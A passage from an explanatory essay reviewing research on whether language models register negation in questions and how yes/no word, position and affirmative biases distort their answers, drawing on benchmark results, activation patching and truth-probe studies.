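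The calculation fails completely if the pollster is wrong about what "yes" and "no" mean. Suppose that 20% of people believe that the Pope endorsed Trump, and that a pollster asks half his sample "Did Pope Francis endorse Donald Trump?" and the other half "Did Pope Francis not endorse Donald Trump?" Everyone reads carefully and answers by the polarity mapping, like Carla on the clinic's form, so 20% say "yes" and 80% say "no" to both questions. If the pollster reads the second set of answers by the agreement mapping, he counts the 80% as believers. He then estimates that (20 + 80)/2 = 50% of people believe the claim, and he would get 50% whatever people believed. Their real opinion affects only his estimate of habitual agreement, (20 − 80)/2 = −30 points, which he would mistake for a strong habit of saying "no".

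## Do language models register the negation?

A model that overlooks a negation gives the same answer to a question and to its opposite. The safest test uses an implicit negative such as "Is it false that...?", because the meaning of "yes" then doesn't depend on the mapping. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is the review positive?" and "Is it false that the review is positive?", its answers contradict each other. The model might still be answering "yes" whatever the question, so the test also needs questions to which the right answer is "no".

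### "Is it false that...?"

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) reports such a test, run in October 2026 on typed decision models, which are small models that don't write text. A developer supplies a text and a question about it, and the model returns a probability for each permitted answer. For a yes/no question, it returns only the probability of "yes". The first of these models, Jev, appeared in September 2026 for jobs such as content moderation and sending support tickets to the right department. Jev's internals are secret, so Azizi and colleagues studied four open models that work in the same way, three from the LAYA family and one called VON.

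Researchers took about 2,000 yes/no questions from seven collections. Some asked whether a film review was positive, for example, and others whether a contract clause contained a particular kind of unfair term. The researchers then put "Is it false that" in front of each question.

To compare the two versions, they re-oriented the second score by subtracting it from 1. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to "Is the review positive?" If it takes account of the negation, it should give about 0.2 to "Is it false that the review is positive?" The re-oriented score is then about 0.8, so the decision stays the same. A model that ignores the negation gives 0.8 both times, so its re-oriented score is 0.2, which counts as a reversed decision. A high reversal rate in the table therefore means that the model often gave the same answer to both questions.

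| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, original question | Accuracy, "Is it false that" | Accuracy with a warning | Reversed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 421 million | 64.2% | 35.8% | 35.5% | 98.3% |
| LAYA-EN | 421 million | 65.8% | 34.5% | 34.2% | 98.2% |
| LAYA-ML | 322 million | 64.4% | 37.2% | 36.9% | 96.6% |
| VON | 395 million | 73.8% | 26.3% | 26.9% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 55.9% | 41.1% | 42.5% | 93.3% |
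| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 69.2% | 27.8% | 35.4% | 79.7% |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

The first four models, all from 2026, almost completely ignored the negation. For each of them, the first two accuracies add up to about 100%, as happens when a model's answers stay the same and only the correct answers change. A habit of saying "yes" can't be the main explanation, at least for VON. The correct answers were fairly evenly split between "yes" and "no", so a model that always said "yes" would have been right about half the time, but VON was right on 74% of the original questions.

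The warning to pay attention to the question's polarity made no real difference to these four models. A developer who asks "Is it false that the request is authorized?" would therefore usually get the opposite of the model's answer to the plain question. The model's confidence score would not reveal the problem, because it stays at its normal level.

The last two rows show a baseline, Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model from 2024. Azizi and colleagues used it as a classifier by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The larger version changed its answer on about 20% of the questions, far more often than the typed models did. But this is weak evidence that it understood the negation. Judging by the figures in the table, it had answered only about 43% of those questions correctly in their original form, so it probably changed its answer mostly where it had been unsure.

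### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

All of these models are small. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models in July 2026, including some much larger ones. The open models were:

- Gemma 3 (270 million to 27 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (up to 31 billion)
- Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion)
- DeepSeek-R1 (7 to 32 billion)
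- GPT-oss (20 and 120 billion)
- Aya-Expanse (8 and 32 billion)
- Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion), Granite 3.2 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion)

These models date from 2023 to 2025, except Gemma 4, which is from 2026. The other three models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. All three are from 2026, and their developers do not publish their sizes.

Hasan and colleagues gave language models prompts that state some information and ask what follows from it. One says that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is true that he will probably be there. The right answer is "yes". The researchers then negated these questions in several ways. In one comparison, half the questions began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and the other half began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". The models were right on 52.3% of the first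 kind and 33.6% of the second. The gap was far larger for some of the strongest models. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

These models may register "not" and still lose points, because the benchmark scores answers by the agreement mapping. Under that mapping, a "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" counts as "it is not correct". A model using the polarity mapping would say "yes" to mean that it is correct, and be marked wrong. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the wording is ambiguous, since people can also hear it as a request for agreement. Asking whether the statement is "incorrect" is a better test because it avoids this ambiguity.

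Even there, the overall accuracy is hard to interpret. Eleven of the benchmark's fifteen types of prompt contain a valid inference, for which the right answer to a negated question is "no". A model that always said "no" would therefore score 73%, not far below Opus 4.7's 78.1%. It is more informative to look only at the valid inferences. The report by Hasan and colleagues doesn't list these answers separately for the two wordings, but they can be calculated from each model's accuracy and its overall share of "yes" answers. If v is the share of all questions on which the model wrongly says "yes" about a valid inference, then:

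v = (share of "yes" + 11/15 − accuracy)/2

For Opus 4.7 and "incorrect", this is (0.100 + 0.733 − 0.781)/2 = 0.026. Dividing by 11/15 shows that the model said "yes" to about 4% of the questions about valid inferences. The table gives the same calculation for five models. The first column of percentages comes directly from the benchmark and covers all of its positive wordings.

| Model | "Yes" to positive questions | "Yes" to "incorrect" or "invalid" | "Yes" to "not correct" or "not valid" |
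|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 98% | 0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 13% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 4% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 23% | 69% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 100% | 82% | 86% |

The first three models clearly register "incorrect", because they stop answering "yes" when it appears. With "not correct", they mostly answer "yes" again. Either they register the prefix "in-" but not the word "not", or they register both and use "yes" to affirm the positive sentence. The second explanation seems more likely, but a bare "yes" or "no" isn't enough to confirm it.

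The smallest Qwen model, by contrast, seems biased toward "yes" whatever the question is. It also said "yes" to 97% of the positive questions about invalid inferences, where it should have said "no", so we can't tell much from its answers about whether it registers a negation.

The invalid inferences are a less reliable test. In one prompt, Savir might be at the party, and the question is "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The benchmark's answer is "yes", because "might" does not imply "probably". But "might" doesn't rule out "probably" either, so a careful person could answer "no" to both "Is it true?" and "Is it false?", as some people do with "allow" and "forbid". The second "no" would count as an error. "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" doesn't have this problem, because "yes" is plainly right.

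### Questions that don't ask for yes or no

A question that asks for a name avoids the ambiguity of "yes". "Madrid" is always a wrong answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built a collection of 105,048 examples by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to existing questions. They asked eight models both versions of each question and counted how often the answer changed, using only questions the model had first answered correctly.

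| Model | Parameters | Released | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2024 | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 2025 | 39.1% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 2025 | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 2025 | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not public | 2026 | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 2026 | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not public | 2026 | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 2025 | 62.6% |

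Even the best model in the table repeated its original answer in more than a third of cases. The larger Gemma models did better than the smaller ones, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent commercial model, changed its answer less than half of the time. (The Llama and OLMo figures are averages over four sets of questions instead of six, because these two models can't process images.)

When the models changed their answers, they nearly always chose something of the right kind, such as another city, so it is unlikely that the unusual sentence merely confused them. But people rarely want to know what is not the capital of Spain. A model that treated "not" as a typing error would also answer "Madrid", and so might a helpful person. The rates of repetition may therefore exaggerate how often a model would overlook "not" in a more natural question.

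When a question was negated, the models repeated their original answer more often if they were more confident in it. One might expect the reverse, because someone who is certain that Spain's capital is Madrid knows which city to avoid. The models also tended to favor a particular answer to negated questions, which Yoon and colleagues call a negation bias. A bias toward Paris helps a model with "What is not the capital of Spain?" but not with the same question about France.

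Similar failures occur when the negation is in the text rather than the question. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues, 2022) edited stories to reverse the correct answers to questions about them. In one example, a white kitten named Cotton became a kitten who was not white, and the question was whether Cotton was white. The accuracy of three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, fell by about 20%. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, also failed to respond properly to these changes.

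Recent studies show that some commercial models from 2026 still make mistakes with negation, but none of the studies tested the strongest models of October 2026. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so their results describe immediate answers. A model that first works out what the question means might do better.

### A negation that is registered but too weak

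A model that repeats "Madrid" may still have processed the "not". To check, Yoon and colleagues examined the internal processing of four of the open models, mainly the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers called an activation. It revises these lists in a series of layers before it predicts the next token. The researchers used a technique called activation patching. They ran the model on a question with and without "not", then copied parts of the computation from one run into the other to see which parts affected the answer. They found that "not" mostly affects the answer indirectly. It changes the activations for words such as "the capital of", which then change the activation at the end of the question, where the model forms its answer.

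Negating a question changed the model's activation at the end of the question in a similar direction, whatever the question was about. The changes had an average similarity of 0.853 to the mean change, which the researchers call the negation signal, where 1 means exactly the same direction. When they subtracted this signal from the activation, the model went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

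This signal has three effects in the later layers:

1. Some components retrieve less information about the original answer, "Madrid".
2. Others give more weight to the kind of answer required, in this case a city.
3. A third group promotes particular candidates, such as Paris.

The model weakens "Madrid", strengthens a favored alternative, and gives whichever answer is then stronger. It therefore doesn't seem to identify Madrid as the capital and then exclude it.

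In the failed cases, all of this still happened, but less strongly. One component that helps to retrieve the original answer normally directs about 37% of its attention to words such as "Spain". That share fell to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17.2% when it repeated the original one. Doubling the effect of the third group of components changed the answer in about 41% of the failed cases, which supports the idea that the original effect was too weak.

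A model that repeats "Madrid" is therefore only partly like Anna, who overlooked the "not" on the clinic's form. The model registers the negation, but its original answer outweighs it. This may explain why confident answers are harder to change. Yoon and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to make larger corrections when its original answer was more confident. The share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on the kind of questions used in training, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on average across the other five sets. They did not test yes/no questions, so this may not explain the failures with "Is it false that".

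### Reading truth from activations

Other researchers have tried to bypass the model's answers altogether by looking for signs of what it represents as true. They use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. A simple probe works like this:

1. The researcher gives the model many statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and records the activation at the end of each.
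2. She labels each statement true or false.
3. She trains the probe to predict the label from the activation.

If the probe is linear, it defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and true statements lie further along it than false ones. Researchers call this a truth direction.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to do this without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and adds each possible answer in turn, so that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". One of the two must be right and the other wrong. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, and training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

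loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. A probe could meet this requirement by always giving 0.5 to both, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. The table shows three examples.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
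| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Before training, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could achieve a low loss by detecting which word came last.

The probe was tested on ten sets of questions and six models released between 2019 and 2021. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for a preference for one answer. (These averages leave out T0, which had been trained on most of the questions.) In another test, a series of wrong answers preceded the question, to encourage the model to continue making mistakes. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. UnifiedQA was the only model significantly affected.

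The method has two relevant weaknesses. First, the last two rows of the table have the same loss, so the training does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the better result, although they also describe how one could in principle decide without labels. Second, truth may not be the only feature that differs between the two texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the next most prominent difference may be something other than the model's knowledge.

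### Why probes failed on "not"

Early supervised probes had trouble with negation. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on positive statements only, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on the same statements with "not" added. They concluded that it had learned a feature that only correlated with truth in its training examples. Marks and Tegmark then found that a linear probe trained on both positive and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics, while one trained only on positive statements failed on negated ones.

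Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. They collected statements on six topics and added "not" to each, so that the false "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" became the true "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'". Their main model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They approximated the activation a of each statement as:

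a ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here μ is the average activation for the set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction is t_G, and the polarity-sensitive direction is t_P. Substituting the values of τ and p gives four cases.

| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | μ + t_G + t_P | μ − t_G − t_P |
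| Negated | μ + t_G − t_P | μ − t_G + t_P |

Moving along t_G always leads from false statements to true ones. Moving along t_P does the same for positive statements but the reverse for negated ones.

A probe trained only on positive statements can't distinguish the two directions, so it learns something like their sum, t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the difference between true and false lies along t_G − t_P. Whether the probe works on them depends on the product of these two directions:

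(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones. If the two vectors are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it ranks the false ones higher. A real probe will not point exactly along the sum, but the calculation shows how a probe could be perfect on positive statements and reversed on negated ones.

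Bürger and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well each direction separated true from false statements. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. The general direction scored 0.98 on positive and negated statements together. The polarity-sensitive direction scored close to 1 on positive statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The researchers found the same pair of directions in five other models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

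### What later work changed

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) showed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that this result depends on the layer. Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12 of their main model. Poulis and colleagues studied every layer of four Llama and Gemma models from 2024, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers.

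In that model, a probe trained on positive statements about cities was nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it systematically classified true statements as false. By the middle layers it worked well on both. The relative strength of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and after that the general direction explained more. This fits the calculation above. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions at layer 12 reflect a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

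They also found that the general direction has limits. Probes trained on simple facts did not work well on statements that required counting several cities, or on multi-step arithmetic.

Other recent results support the finding that a probe can handle negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the kind of probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, that study found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that the general truth direction in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored perfectly on positive and negated statements when each set was scored separately.

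A probe could get such results from the wording alone if true and false statements used different words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training a classifier on the words without any activations. On one of Marks and Tegmark's tests, in which probes trained on statements about cities judged negated statements about Spanish words, this classifier was 50% accurate, no better than chance. The published probes had reached 96% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 99% on the 70-billion-parameter one.

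These results are good evidence that models register "not" in simple factual statements. To represent "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as true, a model must combine what it has learned about Paris with the "not". But the probes show only that this information is present in the model, not that the model uses it when it answers a question. Poulis and colleagues left the connection between truth directions and the models' answers to future work.

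### Could a probe show what "yes" affirms?

If a model answers "Yes" to "Is Paris not in France?", a probe might confirm that it represents "Paris is in France" as true. This would not explain why the model said "Yes", because it might have overlooked "not" or used the polarity mapping.

Contrast-consistent search can't distinguish between the mappings either. The true answer to this question is "Yes" under the polarity mapping and "No" under the agreement mapping. Exactly one answer is true under each mapping, so the loss is equally low, as in the last two rows of the table above.

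A probe trained on labeled examples has a better chance, because the labels determine which end of its direction means "true". A researcher could train it on questions with unambiguous answers, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is it false that Paris is in France? No", and then apply it to "Is Paris not in France? Yes". If the probe classed this as false, the model would be treating "Yes" as confirming that Paris is not in France, which is the agreement mapping. If the probe classed it as true, the model would be either using the polarity mapping or overlooking "not". To tell which, the researcher would also need to check whether "not" had changed the activations, perhaps by looking for something like the negation signal.

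An existing truth probe probably wouldn't work for this. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. Probes trained on plain statements also became much less accurate in some layers. Even a successful probe would show how the model interprets a "Yes" that someone else has written, which may differ from how it chooses its own answer.

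None of the probing studies described here tested which proposition a "yes" affirms. The experiment by Poulis and colleagues comes closest, since it examined activations just before the model would answer whether a statement was correct. But the question was phrased positively, "Is the following correct?", and the experiment did not compare the activations with the models' subsequent answers.

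## How much of a model's answer is a preference for a word or position?

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards "no" however a dilemma was worded. Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. If you would help, you answer "yes" to "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and "no" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" A model that says "no" to both advises a user who asks the first question to stay in the meeting and a user who asks the second to leave it. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses such a pair to illustrate the finding.

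This is like Ben, who would have given the same answer if the clinic's form had asked the opposite question. The studies tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In one, the researchers adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports that the average gap between the "yes" and "no" versions was 4.6 percentage points for people, and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models.

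Cheung and colleagues also found that the models usually favored doing nothing over taking action, and did so more strongly than people. This bias differs from a preference for the word "no", which is revealed only by answers that contradict each other. A model that always favors inaction gives consistent answers, such as "no" to leaving the meeting and "yes" to staying.

The preference seems to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. The original version, trained only to predict text, did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments.

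### Does the preference go towards "no" or "yes"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also concluded that models favor "no", but his own figures point mostly the other way. He tested five models on nine tasks with legal texts, such as deciding whether a contract clause limits someone's liability. Seven tasks were in English, one in German and one in Polish. He asked each question in five ways, as in this example:

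- Neutral: "What kind of clause is this?", with the answers "Valid" and "Void"
- Yes/no: "Is this clause valid?"
- Agree: "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Negated: "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Disagree: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

Option A is the category named in the last four questions, and option B is the other one. Braun expected that a habit of agreeing would produce more answers for A on the first four questions. Instead, the models usually answered "no" to English yes/no questions more often than they chose B on the neutral question. Four of the five models also leaned towards "no" on the "disagree" questions, relative to the neutral question, although "no" there means A. He therefore concluded that the models were biased towards the word "no", whether it meant A or B.

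A simpler test is to combine the answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions. A consistent model gives opposite answers to the two, so exactly half of its answers are "yes", however it interprets the clauses. Braun doesn't report the combined shares, but you can get them by adding up his counts.

| Model | "Yes" to "agree", English | "Yes" to "disagree", English | Combined, English | Combined, German | Combined, Polish |
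|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67% | 59% | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 42% | 78% | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 75% | 53% | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 38% | 92% | 65% | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% | 50% | 66% |

In English, four of the five models answered "yes" more often than a consistent model would, and GPT-4o was almost exactly balanced. All five favored "yes" in Polish, while the German results were mixed. These calculations rely on the labels in Braun's table, which list the words the models used.

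Braun reached the opposite conclusion because he used the same baseline for the "agree" and "disagree" questions. The smaller Llama model chose A 2,915 times and B 479 times in reply to the neutral English questions. If it had kept to those judgments, it would have said "no" 479 times to the "agree" questions and 2,915 times to the "disagree" questions, where "no" means A. It actually said "no" 1,115 and 1,390 times, respectively. Braun compared both figures with 479 and so found increases of 133% and 190%. The second figure should be compared with 2,915, which gives a fall of 52%. With the same correction, "no" answers to the "disagree" questions fall for all five models.

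The neutral answers aren't a good baseline. In the liability task, the smaller Llama model answered "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses, although only half of them contained a cap. "Cap" was both the first answer listed and the name of what the model had to find. A preference for the first position or for that word could have inflated the count for A, even though the neutral prompt didn't use "yes" or "no".

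Overlooking the "dis" in "disagree" can't explain the extra "yes" answers from Mistral and the larger Llama model. Both said "yes" to fewer than half of the "agree" questions, so if they had read "disagree" as "agree", their share of "yes" answers across both wordings would have stayed below 50%. Instead, both said "yes" far more often when the question contained "disagree". Misreading could explain the results for the smaller Llama model and Gemma, which said "yes" to most of the "agree" questions, but the smaller Llama model would have had to misread about three-quarters of the "disagree" questions, and Gemma more than half.

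The other limitation is that Braun always listed "Yes" before "No", so the extra "yes" answers may reflect a preference for the first option rather than for the word. GPT-4o's 49% shows only that it answered "yes" to both questions about as often as it answered "no" to both, not that its answers were consistent.

An earlier test by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), which Braun describes, found no consistent pattern. They turned 176 survey questions into yes/no questions by adding phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and tested older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3. Braun objected that a "yes" to such questions is ambiguous. Under Goodhue's rule for the fronted "n't", it may be less ambiguous than he feared, but "wouldn't you say" also suggests that the asker expects agreement. In Braun's English data, changing "Do you agree" to "Don't you agree" raised the share of "yes" by 4 to 8 points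 for every model, an influence separate from a fixed preference for "yes".

### Separating the word from its position

To tell whether a model favors a word or a position, researchers have to change one and keep the other the same. Huang (2026) did this with 20 moral dilemmas in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a different study from *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. Nearly all the dilemmas came word for word from earlier research, including the study by Cheung and colleagues. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered about 1.35 million questions, in 23 configurations that differed mainly in how much reasoning Huang requested. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two, which were about veterinary medicine.

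Each dilemma has one course of action that breaks a moral rule for the greater good and one that follows the rule. Huang asked the model whether it approved of a course and, in a separate question, whether it opposed that course. In half the questions, Huang told the model to answer "yes or no", and in the other half, "no or yes".

Let p₁ be the share of answers that support the rule-breaking course when "yes" is the word that supports it, and p₂ the share when "no" is that word. The contrast between them is:

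d = p₁ − p₂

A consistent model has d = 0, one that always says "yes" has d = 1, and one that always says "no" has d = −1. Hill and Roberts halve this difference to estimate acquiescence in balanced keying.

Huang calculates d separately for the two printed orders:

word = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first)/2

position = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first)/2

A preference for a word pushes d in the same direction under both orders, so it survives the addition and disappears from the subtraction. A preference for the first or last option changes direction when the order changes, so the reverse happens. Adding the two equations gives:

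d with "yes" first = word + position

The most biased configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, had a contrast of −0.91 with "yes" printed first. The first row of the table below gives Huang's figures for this order. The second row and the last column follow from the equations.

| Printed order | Word | Position | Contrast d | Answers that are "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.91 | about 5% |
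| "no or yes" | −0.70 | +0.21 | −0.49 | about 25% |

Sonnet 4.5 favored the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever option came last. With the usual order, "yes or no", both preferences led to "no", and almost every answer was "no". Reversing the order would make the preferences oppose each other, but it would remove only about half of the contrast.

These figures are less precise than they look because they use only the sets of matching questions in which Huang's program could read every answer, which were 43% of the sets for this configuration. The direction is clear, but the readable answers may not be typical.

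In this test, both Gemini models favored the first option, while every Claude model with a sizable position preference favored the last. Some models favored the opposite position when the test used other pairs of labels. An evaluator therefore can't apply the same correction to every model from one company, or even to one model across all types of question.

### Letters instead of "yes" and "no"

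Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters to separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for giving an affirmative answer. Reversing the order can't separate the two, because "yes" is always affirmative. One prompt asks whether the model approves of the action and tells it to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Huang also replaced "approve" with "oppose", swapped the meanings of A and B, and changed the order in which the prompt listed them. Combining these changes gives eight versions of each question.

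Swapping the letters matters because letters can also bias answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

Verdict attachment is Huang's term for a model's tendency to choose the affirmative answer whichever letter represents it and wherever it appears. The table compares three models without reasoning.

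| Model | Contrast d | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

(Luna's position figure is the difference between the two before it.)

For the Claude models, the near-zero verdict attachment helps rule out other causes. A model with mixed feelings might sincerely say that it neither approves nor opposes, as people do with "allow" and "forbid", but it should then also choose the letter for "no" both times. A model that overlooked the difference between "approve" and "oppose" should keep making the same mistake with letters. Sonnet 4.5's bias nearly vanished when letters replaced "yes" and "no", which suggests that it was mostly a bias toward the word "no", though the result with letters rests on only 11 of the 18 dilemmas.

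GPT-5.6 Luna looks like the opposite case. Its contrast was close to zero with "yes" and "no", so it would pass a test that used those labels, but with letters it strongly favored the affirmative (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58). It also favored the affirmative with other labels, including numbers and plus and minus signs.

Huang is partly right that balanced yes/no questions can't expose this preference. "Yes" and the affirmative always go together, so these questions can't separate a preference for one from a preference for the other. But a general preference for affirmative answers should still produce extra "yes" answers to both "approve" and "oppose", and Luna's answers showed no such excess. Either a preference for the word "no" cancelled Luna's preference for the affirmative, or the preference for the affirmative appears mainly when the model has to answer with labels. Either way, Luna's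 yes/no answers were nearly balanced on average, so replacing the words with letters to avoid bias would have added bias.

Another of Huang's tests replaced the entire question with one about the opposite action, much as "Do you stay?" could replace "Do you leave?", instead of only replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's preference for the affirmative fell from +0.42 to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the intervals all included zero. The preference therefore depended heavily on the original verbs, so one can't assume that Luna favors affirmative answers in general.

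In each of the 23 configurations, at least one of Huang's measures differed reliably from zero. This was still true of 20 after correcting for the number of comparisons and ignoring very small effects. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest preference for "yes", and Sonnet 4.5 had the largest for "no".

### Close decisions are the most vulnerable

A preference for a word matters most when the model has no clear preference between the two courses of action. To measure this, Huang also asked the models to rate each course on numerical scales, using 24 versions of the rating question. The difference between the average ratings, θ, runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning that the model rates the courses equally. Huang then describes the yes/no answers with this formula:

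p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here p is the probability of supporting the first course, and m is the strength of the preference for a word or position. The formula adds m when that preference favors the first course and subtracts m when it favors the other. The parameter s describes how gradually the answers change with θ. If s is small, even a slight difference in the ratings produces a nearly certain answer.

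Suppose a model favors "yes" with m = 0.3, and s = 0.2. The table shows how often it would support the first course.

| Difference in ratings (θ) | "Yes" supports the course | "No" supports the course | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 64 points |
| 0.4 | 97% | 62% | 35 points |
| 0.8 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 7 points |

The same preference almost decides the first case and barely affects the third. A test made up of easy questions can therefore make a biased model look consistent. Huang thinks this happened with Gemini 3 Flash, which was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning also had a small contrast, but it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so its answers do seem to have been robust to the choice between "yes" and "no". People are more likely to ask for advice about close decisions than obvious ones, so an average over many questions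 may understate how much the bias affects them.

### What happens when the model reasons first

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. It moved the contrast closer to zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. At its maximum setting, Opus 5's biases were all small.

Reasoning affected some biases more than others. At the maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost lost its preference for the last option (from −0.13 to −0.02), but its preference for a word didn't detectably change. GPT-5.4 mini's contrast rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort. GPT-5.6 Luna's contrast hardly changed, while the other measure improved.

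| Luna's reasoning effort | Contrast with "yes" and "no" | Verdict attachment with letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.08 | +0.42 |
| Low | −0.07 | +0.32 |
| High | −0.09 | +0.22 |

Models don't always reason when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of its answers, Sonnet 5 in 99.1% and Luna in 60.5%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven tokens. A test that finds no difference between low effort and no reasoning may therefore have compared answers produced in the same way. Huang recommends reporting how much reasoning each model did.

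### Does asking for agreement produce it?

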